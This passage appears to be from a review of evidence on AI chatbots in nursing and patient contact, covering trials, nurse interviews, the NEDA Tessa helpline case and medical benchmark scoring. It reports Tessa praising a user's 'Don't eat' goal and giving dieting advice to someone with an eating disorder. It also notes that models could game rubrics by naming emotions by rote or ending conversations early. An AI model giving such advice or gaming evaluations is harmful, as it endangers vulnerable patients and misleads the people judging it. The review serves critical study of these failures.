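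The evaluation estimated that each automated call still took 8.9 minutes of a nurse's time, including checking the transcript and ringing the patient back. Nurses guessed that they had needed 20 minutes per patient without the system. If both figures are right, the system more than halves the time nurses spend on each patient, which could give them time for patients who need a longer conversation.

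Both figures are uncertain, however. The study had no comparison group of patients whom nurses phoned in the usual way during the same period. The researchers calculated the 8.9 minutes from the gaps between consecutive signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more. Some of the excluded gaps were probably lunch breaks, but others could have been long calls to worried patients, a problem that also affected the logs of portal messages.

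El Arab and colleagues found four patient-facing systems in live or prospective evaluations, none of which made calls after discharge. These calls are harder than calls before a procedure, which can follow a checklist, because the caller has to work out whether "a bit sore" means an infection and whether the patient is coping.

Another way to keep nurses involved is to have them read the conversation afterward. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* describes a trial in which patients with blood diseases talked to a model, and nurses then reviewed the exchange and explained anything the model had missed. This is a reasonable safeguard for education, but for triage it would work only if the nurse read the conversation before the patient went home or decided to wait.

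The evidence for public triage services is weaker than for these systems. The Sussex pilot behind the NHS App's tool measured little of a receptionist's work. More detailed tests often use invented patients. For example, El Arab and colleagues describe an emergency triage system that matched the expected urgency exactly in 188 of 216 standard cases, with software playing both patient and clinician. They found no study, in any setting, of what happened after an AI error harmed someone or of who took responsibility for it. Taking responsibility is part of relational work, so this gap matters as much as the missing data on reassurance.

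### Patience, night access, language and disclosure

The best-supported advantage of chatbots is patience. At the Shenzhen reception desk, the chatbot reduced the share of conversations with negative emotion by about two thirds. Software can stay polite however many times people ask about the printing machine, and people who hear badly or are easily confused may benefit most.

Patients can use a chatbot at night, but it is less clear how safe it is to rely on one then. The reception and PreA trials took place during hospital visits, with staff nearby, and AMIE's patients had booked sessions that a doctor watched. None of these trials tested a chatbot with frightened people alone at home. People in that position might benefit more than the trial patients did, because they have no one else to ask, but a mistake could also do them more harm.

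Models can converse in many languages, which could help patients who now wait for an interpreter or rely on a relative. But AMIE's study accepted only patients whose records listed English as their main language. PreA uses simplified wording for people who read poorly, and it shortened consultations for patients at every level of education.

People may also tell a machine things they would hide from a nurse. Kimani accepts that chatbots can offer privacy, easier disclosure and immediate answers. The large trials were poorly suited to testing whether people disclose more to a chatbot. The reception trial and PreA both excluded people with psychological disorders, and AMIE's study excluded anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Patients in the AMIE study also knew that a doctor was watching. The exclusions were sensible precautions, but they removed many of the people for whom disclosure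 matters most, so the trials may have underestimated both the benefits and the risks.

### Continuity

These studies stopped measuring the relationship soon after the conversation:

| Evaluation | Compared with | Relational outcomes | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception chatbot | Nurses | Friendliness and respect, negative emotion, rated empathy | Straight after the conversation |
| PreA | Doctors with no history in advance | Doctor's attentiveness and regard, ease of communication | After the consultation |
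| AMIE | No comparison group | Handling of concerns, fostering a relationship | Survey after the visit; records at eight weeks, for the diagnosis |
| Zhang and colleagues | Physicians | Anxiety, empathy | After surgery |
| Li and colleagues | Same chatbot without tutorials | Rated empathy | End of the session |

AMIE's researchers had eight weeks of medical records but used them to check the diagnosis. El Arab and colleagues note that studies of the four patient-facing systems they reviewed, including the reception chatbot and PreA, reported no data on missed nursing care or lasting effects on patients. Tao and colleagues themselves call for longer follow-up.

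A trial that covers only a patient's first conversation with a chatbot can't show how the patient will feel about it once the novelty wears off. Patients who enjoy describing their symptoms to a chatbot once may like it less by the sixth time, or they may come to prefer it. Such a trial also can't show whether a patient who got poor advice will ask for help next time, and it leaves out the information that a nurse or a model would gather about a patient over the years.

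If a chatbot takes every first call, receptionists and nurses will have fewer chances to get to know patients, and the effect on their judgement might take years to appear. But staff could also learn more about each patient from the chatbot's summaries than they would have from a hurried call.

The people who took part were also willing and fairly easy to talk to. Recruitment for AMIE was so slow that the team raised the payment from 25 to 50 dollars halfway through, and participants needed a computer, not just a mobile phone. The reception trial included nobody over 60. The results may therefore not apply to older people with several illnesses, who use health services heavily and have the most to gain from a nurse who remembers them.

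Many patients also get little continuity from human clinicians. AMIE's patients often saw whichever doctor had a free slot, and people who phone an out-of-hours line usually reach a stranger. A model with access to every earlier conversation might retain more of a patient's history than a rotating team does. Researchers would have to follow the same patients through many contacts to find out whether this benefits them.

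## Interviews, surveys and case reports from patients and staff

Some researchers have asked patients how they feel about a model after weeks of use, and asked staff how AI has changed their work or might change it. The answers need to be sorted by whether they describe a tool the person uses every day or one the person has only imagined.

### Four weeks of patients' diaries

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) recruited people in China who had a current health problem and expected several medical visits in the coming month. For four weeks, participants kept a diary of their consultations with language models and with clinicians. The 25 people in the final sample wrote 587 entries, of which 478 involved only a model, 29 only a clinician and 80 both. Participants chose the models themselves, and most used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

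All 25 said the models gave them emotional support, and more than half of the entries mentioned it. A woman with a knee problem said that some hospital doctors were impatient, but that she could go into great detail with the model without worrying that it would dismiss her question. Another feared that doctors would think her reckless for needing a gynaecological check at her age. After talking to Doubao she felt encouraged and went for the check, which she might otherwise have avoided.

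Some participants also used models for follow-up. After surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, one woman asked a model every day about her recovery, and wrote that it helped her tell normal healing from signs that she needed a doctor. A nurse's follow-up calls would have dealt with similar questions. But the woman had to start every conversation, and the model couldn't alert the hospital if her answers were worrying.

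Repeated use affected people differently. A woman with kidney stones at first saw the model as a machine that recited rules, but by her 25th entry she compared it to an old friend. Another participant complained that it couldn't remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. A third said it was like a "player" who repeats the same lines to everyone.

The diaries record how patients felt about the advice, which is a poor guide to whether it was right. Cao and colleagues warn that a gentle, well-organised answer could calm somebody who needs urgent treatment. One woman with uterine disease put off agreeing to surgery that her doctor wanted to schedule that day because she wanted to discuss it with the model and her family first, which could have been sensible or dangerous.

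The participants were also unusually suited to this kind of help. Their average age was 25, nearly all had degrees, and all had used models for health questions before. Of the 42 people who started, seven dropped out and the researchers excluded ten whose diaries were too brief or off topic. Participants earned $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for days without a consultation, which gave them a small incentive to consult a model daily. The study is therefore better evidence of how these conversations can help willing users than of how often patients want them.

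### Nurses who expect AI and nurses who use it

For *Navigating artificial intelligence in home healthcare*, Karnehed, Larsson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 nurses in 2023 who treat wounds in patients' homes in two Swedish municipalities. Most of the nurses had little or no experience of AI at work, so their comments about it were mainly predictions, though they could draw on up to 27 years of experience when discussing wound care.

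The nurses thought continuity was essential. Wound treatment can hurt, and patients trusted it more when the same nurse came each time and already knew when they took their painkillers and whether they preferred a chair or the bed. The nurses also relied on touch and smell. One explained that skin can look fine but sink when pressed. Another said that a photograph can make grey-green tissue look yellow. A model can't press or smell a wound, although it could ask the person in the room to do so.

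The nurses expected AI to be useful for documentation, tracking healing and suggesting the type of wound. They feared that it would reduce patients to data points and add to their paperwork. One estimated that digital systems and documentation already took 50–75% of nurses' time, a complaint Pugh also heard from the workers she interviewed. The nurses had also seen some automation first-hand. Automatic medicine dispensers worked well for some patients, but others sent them straight back or threw them down the stairs.

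This experience is a good reason to doubt promises of saved time. It is weaker evidence that a language model would add paperwork, since scribes have modestly reduced paperwork elsewhere. Nurses also have a professional interest in concluding that software can't replace them. Advice from a model might improve wound care. Karnehed and colleagues cite research showing that home-care nurses often know too little about wounds, and only one of the 14 nurses had taken a dedicated university course on them.

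Nurses in China who already use generative AI described it more favourably. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 19 clinical nurses and eight nurse managers between January and April 2026. All of them used generative AI for work at least three times a week, and 17 used it at least 16 times a week. They reported that it cut the time they spent on documentation, literature searches and preparing teaching. Jia and colleagues conclude that this allowed nurses to spend more time talking with patients, giving emotional support and working with families.

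The conclusion is important for the argument about released time, but the evidence for it is thin. Two quotations accompany the finding, one from a nurse whose handover notes now take less work and one from a nurse who feels able to contribute to digital health projects. Neither nurse is quoted as saying that patients got more of anyone's time, and the researchers didn't interview patients. Some of the work saved also wasn't direct patient care, such as research that hospitals require of nurses, slides for presentations and videos for health education competitions. Help with these tasks might give a nurse more free time in the evening without changing what she does during her shift.

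Other participants described the opposite effect. One nurse found it exhausting to correct the model several times before getting anything usable. A manager said that faster paperwork felt like "another whip" because it forced nurses to take on more work. Topaz and Lipschuetz predicted that saved time would be filled this way, though this is only one manager's account. The same manager admitted to uploading research articles to a model instead of reading them closely, and to feeling less motivated to think independently.

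*Nurses' Attitudes and Experiences With Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 interview studies of 234 registered nurses in six countries. In all 13, some nurses used generative AI for practical tasks such as documentation and patient education materials. In 11, nurses worried about its effect on critical thinking, compassion or their professional identity. They thought generative AI could support humane care by taking over administration, but threaten that care by taking over contact with patients. One oncology nurse said that nurses who gave out medicines without talking to patients would struggle to build rapport.

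Wang and colleagues reported moderate to high confidence that these findings represent what nurses think and experience. Their rating does not cover whether nurses' predictions will come true. The reviewers are clinical nurses who use and like generative AI, and they acknowledge that this may have led them to emphasise its benefits.

The review also found that the least experienced users tended to keep their distance from the software, while advanced users treated it as a collaborator. Experience may remove the worry, or nurses who were less worried to begin with may have been more willing to use the software.

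### Peer specialists and the people they support

Peer specialists have lived with mental illness or addiction and work with others going through it. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) spoke to 16 peer specialists and 10 service users from an organisation in New Jersey. The researchers showed them comic strips about a proposed tool that would recommend services, benefits and activities during support sessions. None of the service users had used generative AI during peer support, and ten of the specialists said they did not use it often, so most of the discussion was about a future tool.

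Both groups saw uses for a language model, such as turning scattered notes into a short summary and explaining complicated benefit rules in plain language. One service user, who couldn't get anyone at Social Security to answer the phone, thought a model could work out what to do next. Participants also feared that a model's advice would ignore how people live. A specialist pointed out that "get 8 hours of sleep" is useless to somebody who doesn't know where they will sleep that night. Another worried that a model would refer people to a service in the next town when no bus goes there.

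Peer specialists could lose what Peng and colleagues call relational authority. People accept a peer specialist's guidance because the specialist has faced similar problems and treats them as an equal. If the specialist passes on absurd advice from a model, the service user may blame the specialist and stop trusting them. The Duke survey experiment couldn't test this because its readers had no such relationship with a specialist.

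A few participants described using models themselves. One specialist had asked a model how to contact a housing authority and got two wrong web addresses, a street address that didn't seem to exist and a dead phone number. Another had received unsuitable suggestions for people in supportive housing until she told the model that the residents would be cynical, jaded and burnt out. Software that checks a current directory could prevent most of the contact errors, but fixing the unsuitable suggestions took somebody who knew the residents.

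The service users joined through the specialists' networks, so they probably got on well with the people who supported them. People who had found peer support unhelpful might have been keener on the software.

### Whether task, setting or actual use explains the differences

| Study | Participants | Experience with the models | Main basis of their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 25 patients, China | All had used them for health before | Four weeks of use |
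| Karnehed and colleagues | 14 home-care nurses, Sweden | Little or none at work | Expectations of AI, experience of older systems |
| Jia and colleagues | 27 nurses and managers, China | At least three times a week | Regular use |
| Wang and colleagues | 234 nurses, six countries | From almost none to advanced | Both |
| Peng and colleagues | 16 peer specialists and 10 service users, US | Mostly little in peer support | Invented scenarios |

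The Swedish and Chinese nurses disagree much less than they seem to once we compare their views of the same task. The Swedish nurses also expected AI to help with documentation. The Chinese nurses used it heavily but said it played no part in hands-on procedures, and one thought that empathy and physical dexterity would be very hard to replicate.

The Swedish and Chinese nurses do differ on whether the software saves time, and actual use probably affects their answers. The Swedish nurses were judging by older systems in 2023, while the Chinese nurses were describing tools they used in 2026, when models were far better. But Jia and colleagues recruited only regular users, which excluded any nurse who had tried a model, found that it made more work and given up. The study therefore can't show how often the software saves time.

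Setting explains some of the rest. A home-care nurse may have to use a kitchen chair as a table. Swedish rules prevented staff from reading one another's digital notes, even within a municipality, so they phoned or met instead. A better model wouldn't remove those calls and meetings unless the rules changed too. In peer support, the relationship is the main service, so a specialist who keeps looking at a screen risks more than a nurse who uses a model to draft a leaflet. The Chinese patients were comparing models with crowded hospitals where a consultation often lasts a few minutes. Patients who can easily reach a nurse they know might be less impressed.

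### The eating disorders helpline and Tessa

In 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, closed its helpline and planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. Tessa was mostly scripted and far less capable than current models, but the case is still one of the best-documented examples of a service replacing human contact with software.

The National Eating Disorders Association's helpline had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. It had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. One volunteer recalled an 11-year-old girl in Greece who was afraid she would get into trouble if she told her parents about her illness. The volunteers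 told her that it wasn't her fault and suggested ways to explain the illness to her parents. Another volunteer said that some people came back repeatedly because they had nobody else to talk to.

NEDA described the job more narrowly. In an email to volunteers, it called itself "a referral center and information provider" and said it was not a crisis line. That definition left out the reassurance and the repeat conversations, so a chatbot could do much of the work it covered.

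Contacts to the helpline had more than doubled during the pandemic, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days. NEDA said that volunteers weren't trained for crises and that new reporting duties had raised its legal risk and insurance costs.

Staff gave a different explanation. They told NEDA on 27 March 2023 that their vote to form a union had been certified, and four days later NEDA told them their jobs would end. Fortune (2023) reported that former workers called the move blatantly anti-union, which NEDA denied. In a statement in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can’t Care Like We Do* (2023), the workers said NEDA had accepted that their concerns about working conditions were valid but had refused to take meaningful action. Each side had reason to favor its own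 account, and the timing alone doesn't show which was right.

Tessa's developers had built it to guide users through a course on body image, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or joined a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, a small effect. The odds of not having a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group. Depression and anxiety improved no more than in the waiting-list group.

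These are good results for a cheap prevention programme. But the trial didn't compare Tessa with a helpline, and Tessa was designed to prevent eating disorders, which many helpline users already had. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led the development team, said that Tessa wasn't the "listening ear" that the helpline perhaps had been.

The developers also knew that the chatbot could miss warning signs, and had published a study of its problems and possible solutions, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022). In one exchange that WHYY describes, the chatbot asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user replied "Don't eat", and the chatbot congratulated her on her hard work. A helpline volunteer would almost certainly have recognised that answer as a symptom.

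Tessa failed publicly in a different way when Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot in May 2023 and received dieting advice. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that it recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, to lose one or two pounds a week. According to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, it also suggested buying skin calipers to measure her body fat. Dieting is a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder, though such advice might be harmless to many other people. NEDA took Tessa down but didn't say in its statement whether people would staff the helpline again.

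Developers had written Tessa's responses in advance, so it should not have been able to invent a diet plan. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in a 2022 upgrade. Cass's founder said the contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa had never been purely rule-based, because its makers had described it as including a proprietary AI algorithm.

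Whichever account is right, the trial's results came out before the upgrade, so they weren't evidence about the version that gave Maxwell advice. Fixing the dieting advice would have made Tessa safer, but the 11-year-old in Greece would still have had a course on body image instead of somebody to talk to. A current model could hold that conversation much better than Tessa, though the charity would still need someone to act if she said she was suicidal.

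It is unclear how many people lost support when the helpline closed. NEDA wanted people in crisis to contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line, so some of the work may have moved there. Keeping the helpline as it was would have left many people waiting for a week or more. One volunteer asked why NEDA couldn't have both a chatbot, available at all hours to direct people to a crisis line, and a human helpline for everyone who wanted to talk.

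### Services that added software and kept staff

An Australian team later took an approach closer to the volunteer's suggestion. It developed a chatbot to give adults a single session of support while they wait for eating disorder treatment. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes how patients and psychologists helped design it. The chatbot tells users at the start that it is not a person or a crisis service and can't alert anyone if they are at risk. If it detects a risk, it gives them contact details for crisis services or ends the session.

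InsideOut Institute's *‘It gave me hope’* describes Kelly, a patient who said one session with the institute's chatbot put her on the path to recovery. The team chose fixed responses partly because of what had happened with Tessa, and is now testing generative AI. Kelly's account comes from the institute's own publicity, so it shows that the chatbot can help someone but not how often it does. The chatbot's design at least avoids NEDA's main risk, because users keep their place in the queue for a human clinician.

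Hospitals have also automated routine calls. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, from early 2025, describes an Arkansas hospital whose staff had to phone hundreds of patients every week before their surgery. Many patients answered only in the evening, and the hospital didn't want to pay overtime. An AI assistant now calls the patients, identifies itself as AI, and collects and summarises their records for staff. This seems a sensible use, but the article gives no figures on missed problems, patients' views or nurses' time. The success of the automated pre-procedure calls that El Arab and colleagues reviewed is better documented.

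Nurses' unions told IBJ that hospitals want to replace staff, and there is some basis for the fear. Hippocratic AI advertised its assistants at $9 an hour, against about $40 for a registered nurse, though it later dropped the comparison. Nurses also said they had too little authority to overrule software. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was required to give a patient a large dose of fluid quickly after an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hart realised that the patient was on dialysis and that the fluid could be harmful, but the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. A doctor then intervened. A nurse who reviews automated calls could face the same difficulty, although this alert didn't come from a chatbot.

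Few well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 describe a care service that automated its contact with patients and then brought staff back. This is weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because a hospital that puts nurses back on the phones has little reason to announce it, and its supplier has even less. News outlets report dangerous chatbot advice but not the thousands of uneventful calls. Long-standing human failures can also go unnoticed. Delays of up to 11 days on NEDA's helpline became national news only when NEDA cited them to explain why the helpline was closing.

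## What benchmarks and purchasing rules ask for

The National Eating Disorders Association described its helpline as a referral centre, and a chatbot could do most of the job as described. Most buyers use descriptions of the work that somebody else has written. Developers advertise a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers, and hospitals check products against national rules before buying them. If neither the benchmark nor the rules cover a piece of work, a model may still do it, but the developer gets no credit for it and the hospital has no standard reason to check for it.

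### How HealthBench marks a reply

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and researchers often compare later medical benchmarks with it. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClinConsensus* that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 marking criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

According to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a second model judges which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and a negative result counts as zero.

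In one example, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The assistant suggested fluids, which earned 7 points. It didn't say to call for help, so it missed 10 points and also received a 10-point penalty. It missed another 8 points because it gave no dose for the clotting factor.

Score = (7 − 10) ÷ (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12, which becomes 0

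This seems right for an emergency, where no amount of kindness should make up for failing to call for help. The format also works well here because two people could read the reply and agree on whether it tells the clinician to get help.

HealthBench sorts its criteria into accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Communication quality mainly covers whether the reply is clear, well organised and written at the right level for the reader. Asking a clarifying question comes under context awareness. HealthBench has no category for reassurance or trust, so a reply is scored on them only if a physician wrote a criterion about them for that conversation.

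*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) criticises HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, risk-averse replies. Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, has a similar problem. Physicians who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases met an average of only 10 of the 30 criteria. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria across the full set, even though a stricter judge marked them. The models may have given better advice, but the physicians may also have left out things they would normally say later or ask about first. Scoring a single reply against a checklist can't distinguish between these explanations.

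### How much of the marking concerns relational work

The most useful count comes from *InclusionMed* (2026), a November audit of 388 medical benchmarks published since May 2023. *InclusionMed* kept four and added a private diagnosis benchmark of its own. It rejected others for reasons such as unclear provenance or scores too high to distinguish between good models, and it dropped the original HealthBench because the eight models tested on it scored too similarly. None of the resulting five benchmarks is mainly about helping patients or the public. Of their 1,034 tasks, 32 test patient communication and seven test follow-up and monitoring.

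The team also sorted 2,331 marking items by what they check:

| What the item checks | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 1,211 | 52.0% |
| Completeness | 312 | 13.4% |
| Whether the advice can be acted on | 281 | 12.1% |
| Medical safety | 218 | 9.4% |
| Gathering and clarifying information | 201 | 8.6% |
| Communication, and following instructions | 81 | 3.5% |
| Adapting to circumstances and resources | 27 | 1.2% |

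The share is about 12% if every item about gathering information or communicating counts as relational work. This is an upper estimate because some of the 81 items only check whether the model followed instructions.

Zheng and colleagues published the 73 general criteria that the physicians for their benchmark drew on, which allows a second estimate. Five are clearly about how the model treats the person. They cover "respect, empathy, and humanistic care", not talking down to people, not making health anxiety worse, respecting religious and cultural needs, and supporting the patient's relationship with doctors. Another six cover asking for missing information, clearing up confusion, taking account of the person's circumstances and recommending follow-up. Relational work therefore makes up between 7% and 15% of the list, depending on how broadly it is defined. The physicians adapted the list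 to each case, so its share of the marks could be higher or lower.

A third classification gives a similar result. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, sorted 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' own questions. It put 150, or 13%, in a "not clinical" group that includes formatting and seeking context. Asking the woman with heart failure why she sleeps in a chair would be seeking context, but it is also clearly a clinical question.

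A small share can be reasonable, because a reply about a drug interaction may need ten correct facts and only one kind sentence, and a criterion about listening can carry more points than one about a fact. The more serious limitation is that nearly all these criteria apply to text, so a judge can check that a reply recommends a follow-up appointment but not whether anybody booked it.

Models also seem to do better at some parts of this work than others. The InclusionMed team found that the ten best models on HealthBench Professional all scored higher on patient communication than on any other type of expertise, with a median of 69 out of 100. But on individual marking items, gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66%, and came last for seven of the ten. The Dartmouth team found a similar pattern, with a far larger gap, in much weaker models, which wrote warmly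 but seldom asked questions.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. McKinney and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family than the models it marks, because models can be strongly biased toward their own family's writing. The InclusionMed team followed the official method for OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which uses GPT-5.4 as the judge. The two highest scores for patient communication went to OpenAI models. Those scores may be deserved, but a hospital choosing between suppliers would want a second judge.

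Small technical choices can also affect benchmark scores. According to *MDIA* (2026), 115 of the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional include a second message from the user that refines the question. A widely available scoring program passes only the last message to the model, so the model can't use details from earlier messages, although the criteria are written for a model that has seen the whole exchange.

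### Organising work in MedHELM and newer benchmarks

Bedi and colleagues started from clinicians' work rather than exam questions. With help from 29 clinicians, they listed 121 medical tasks and assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them. The list includes coordinating providers and managing patients' transitions after discharge, both of which Davina Allen would recognise as organising work.

The benchmarks test only part of what the list of tasks covers. In the administrative category, which includes coordination, the five benchmarks involve identifying patients for hospice or specialist care, answering questions about referrals and documentation, and assigning billing codes. None requires a model to get two departments to agree on a plan. The team acknowledges that 15 of its 22 groups of tasks have only one benchmark.

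For the 22 benchmarks with fixed answers, a computer compares the model's answer with the correct one. For the other 13, three models mark each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. One of the 13 tests empathetic replies to a mental health patient, but empathy is not one of the three standard criteria. The prompt for judging consultation notes includes the question "Does the note include all important medical details from the conversation?" If the woman with heart failure had mentioned her husband's death during a visit, the score of a note that left it out would depend on whether the judges counted it as a medical detail.

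Newer benchmarks test organising work more directly. CHI-Bench, one of the four public benchmarks that InclusionMed kept, has 75 cases from American health care administration, 25 of them in care management. The model must use software tools to carry a case through several stages, and it passes only if both the final records and its reasoning are correct. The best models passed 25% of the time. They may be failing on insurance rules rather than coordination, but the benchmark shows that researchers can build checkable tests of work that usually leaves little trace.

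### Rubrics that score the relationship

Some developers include relational work in their scoring. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) uses a five-point scale for "fostering the relationship", adapted from a consensus statement on how physicians should communicate. To score 5, the audiologist must name the patient's emotion, treat the patient's experience as normal, recognise their effort and avoid blame, and the rapport must be "authentic and sustained". A separate scale covers listening.

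A marker can check most of this in a transcript, though "authentic" is a matter of opinion. The danger is that developers can train a model to name an emotion in every reply. According to the title, a rubric guided the engineering of this audiologist. If that rubric resembled the one used for the test, the high scores partly show that the developers met the criteria they were working towards.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests assistants that patients use directly, sets a more modest standard for good conversation. Its scale rewards brevity, clarity and a neutral tone, and fails an assistant that is "overtly judgmental about the patient's choices, lifestyle, or health decisions". If a conversation is too short to assess, the judge gives it 4 out of 5. An assistant could therefore score well on this scale by ending conversations early, although the benchmark's other scales might penalize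 this.

An overall communication score can hide missing content. *CardioBench* (2026), which covers heart care, warns that warm, fluent language may impress a judge even when the reply omits warning signs, alternatives or who is responsible for follow-up. It recommends scoring trust, empathy, understanding and accuracy separately.

*MedConceal* (2026) comes closest to testing what the nurse did with the remark about the chair. Its simulated patients have concerns that they don't volunteer, and success depends on whether the clinician, human or model, uncovers and addresses them. It also measures empathy, but reports it as a description of the clinician's style, separate from the main result. This is a good way to keep pleasant wording from counting as uncovering a concern. But the designers chose the conditions under which a simulated patient reveals a concern, and a real patient may reveal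 one only to somebody they have known for years.

### The same model in four caregiving roles

Most benchmarks assume that one kind of reply is best. But a woman who writes about her father's dementia might want facts, a plan, comfort or just somebody to listen. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's risks change with the role it is told to play.

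They collected 5,000 posts from two online communities for people affected by Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Three models answered every post in each of four roles, which the team developed with clinicians:

- Inform: explain the evidence, with a brief acknowledgement of distress
- Coach: judge how urgent the problem is and give concrete next steps
- Relate: validate feelings and offer reassurance
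- Listen: reflect back what the person said, without directing them.

There were also two comparison conditions. In one, the model had no assigned role, and in the other it only summarised retrieved information. A fourth model then checked each reply for five kinds of risk: inattention, overconfidence, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement, and bias or stigma. Each kind has several yes-or-no questions, and the score is the average share of questions that flagged a problem, regardless of severity. A score of 0.10 means that about one in ten did.

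The table gives the average scores for posts that sought both information and emotional support:

| Model | No role | Inform | Coach | Relate | Listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.072 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.205 | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 0.152 | 0.095 | 0.244 | 0.133 | 0.274 |

Listening was the safest role for Llama and the riskiest for MedGemma, so telling a model to listen doesn't guarantee a safer reply. One possible reason is that these people had also asked for information, which a model doesn't provide if it only reflects their feelings back. The comparison with "no role" is imperfect because the model received retrieved information only in the four roles.

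Goel and colleagues then asked 125 people recruited online to rate some of the replies on qualities such as sincerity and understanding of the writer's emotions. Raters often found the more directive and informative roles more helpful or trustworthy, even where those roles had higher risk scores. This is further evidence that a satisfaction score can reward the wrong thing, but it doesn't prove the raters wrong, since they may have valued a clear plan that the automated judge marked down for sounding too certain.

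The audit goes further than most benchmarks because it uses real posts and treats inattention and uncritical agreement as risks. A buyer could use the same method to check a chatbot in the role it will have. But all three models are small and now dated. Each wrote a single reply to a stranger, and the audit can't show whether anyone felt less alone a week later.

### What 17 hospital studies measured

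Benchmarks test models before hospitals use them, so one might expect studies of live use to fill the gaps. Wang and Wang reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital administration and documentation, and recorded which outcomes each had measured:

| Outcome | Meaning | Studies out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption or readiness | Whether staff use the tool, or the hospital is ready for it | 14 |
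| Acceptability | Whether people trust it and find it usable | 13 |
| Feasibility | Whether the hospital can run it | 13 |
| Appropriateness | Whether it suits the task | 12 |
| Fidelity | Whether people use and check it as intended | 8 |
| Penetration | How far use extends across the hospital | 5 |
| Cost | What it costs to put into practice | 1 |
| Sustainability | Whether use lasts | 1 |
| Equity | Whether benefits and errors fall evenly | 0 |

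These counts don't describe the whole field, because Wang and Wang chose 38 of more than 1,800 records partly by judgement and kept 17 as core studies. One researcher did the screening and the other checked it. Still, only one of the 17 studies reported the cost of implementation, which is striking because saving money is a common reason to buy the software.

Relational work has no row of its own. Researchers could count it under acceptability if they asked patients whether they trusted the service, or under fidelity if the intended process included a phone call. The missing equity results also matter here, because a scribe that works badly for patients with strong accents could leave their doctors with more typing and less time to listen. An average across all patients might not show this.

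One trial in the review suggests that a better process may not lead to better health. Hospitals used AI to extract data on sepsis care and give staff feedback. Compliance with the recommended steps was 82.9%, compared with 70.1% without the AI, but the researchers detected no change in intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. Similarly, if a hospital added "asked an open question" to its checklist, staff might ask more open questions without any other benefit.

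Averages can also hide serious errors. In a pilot of discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients, the median time to write one fell from 23 minutes to 10. Nine of the 11 summaries that reviewers checked for safety contained at least one error that a therapist had to catch. The time saving may still be worthwhile, but only if somebody checks the summaries, which uses some of the 13 minutes saved.

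Wang and Wang propose that hospitals set three kinds of threshold before they start using the software. A stop rule suspends its use after an event such as a serious uncorrected error, even if average results are good. A progression criterion must be met before the hospital expands its use, and a value target compares the software with current practice. They also want the business case to state where released time will go, and audits to record work that has moved to other staff. No hospital has yet tested the scheme as a whole, but these last two requirements address two of the things that can happen to unmeasured work.

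### Purchasing rules in England and the United States

National rules mostly set minimum conditions for a product and leave the buyer to decide whether it is worth having. The main English checklist, the NHS's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria*, was introduced in 2021 and covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. Suppliers must produce a hazard log, which lists ways the product could harm patients and what the supplier has done about each.

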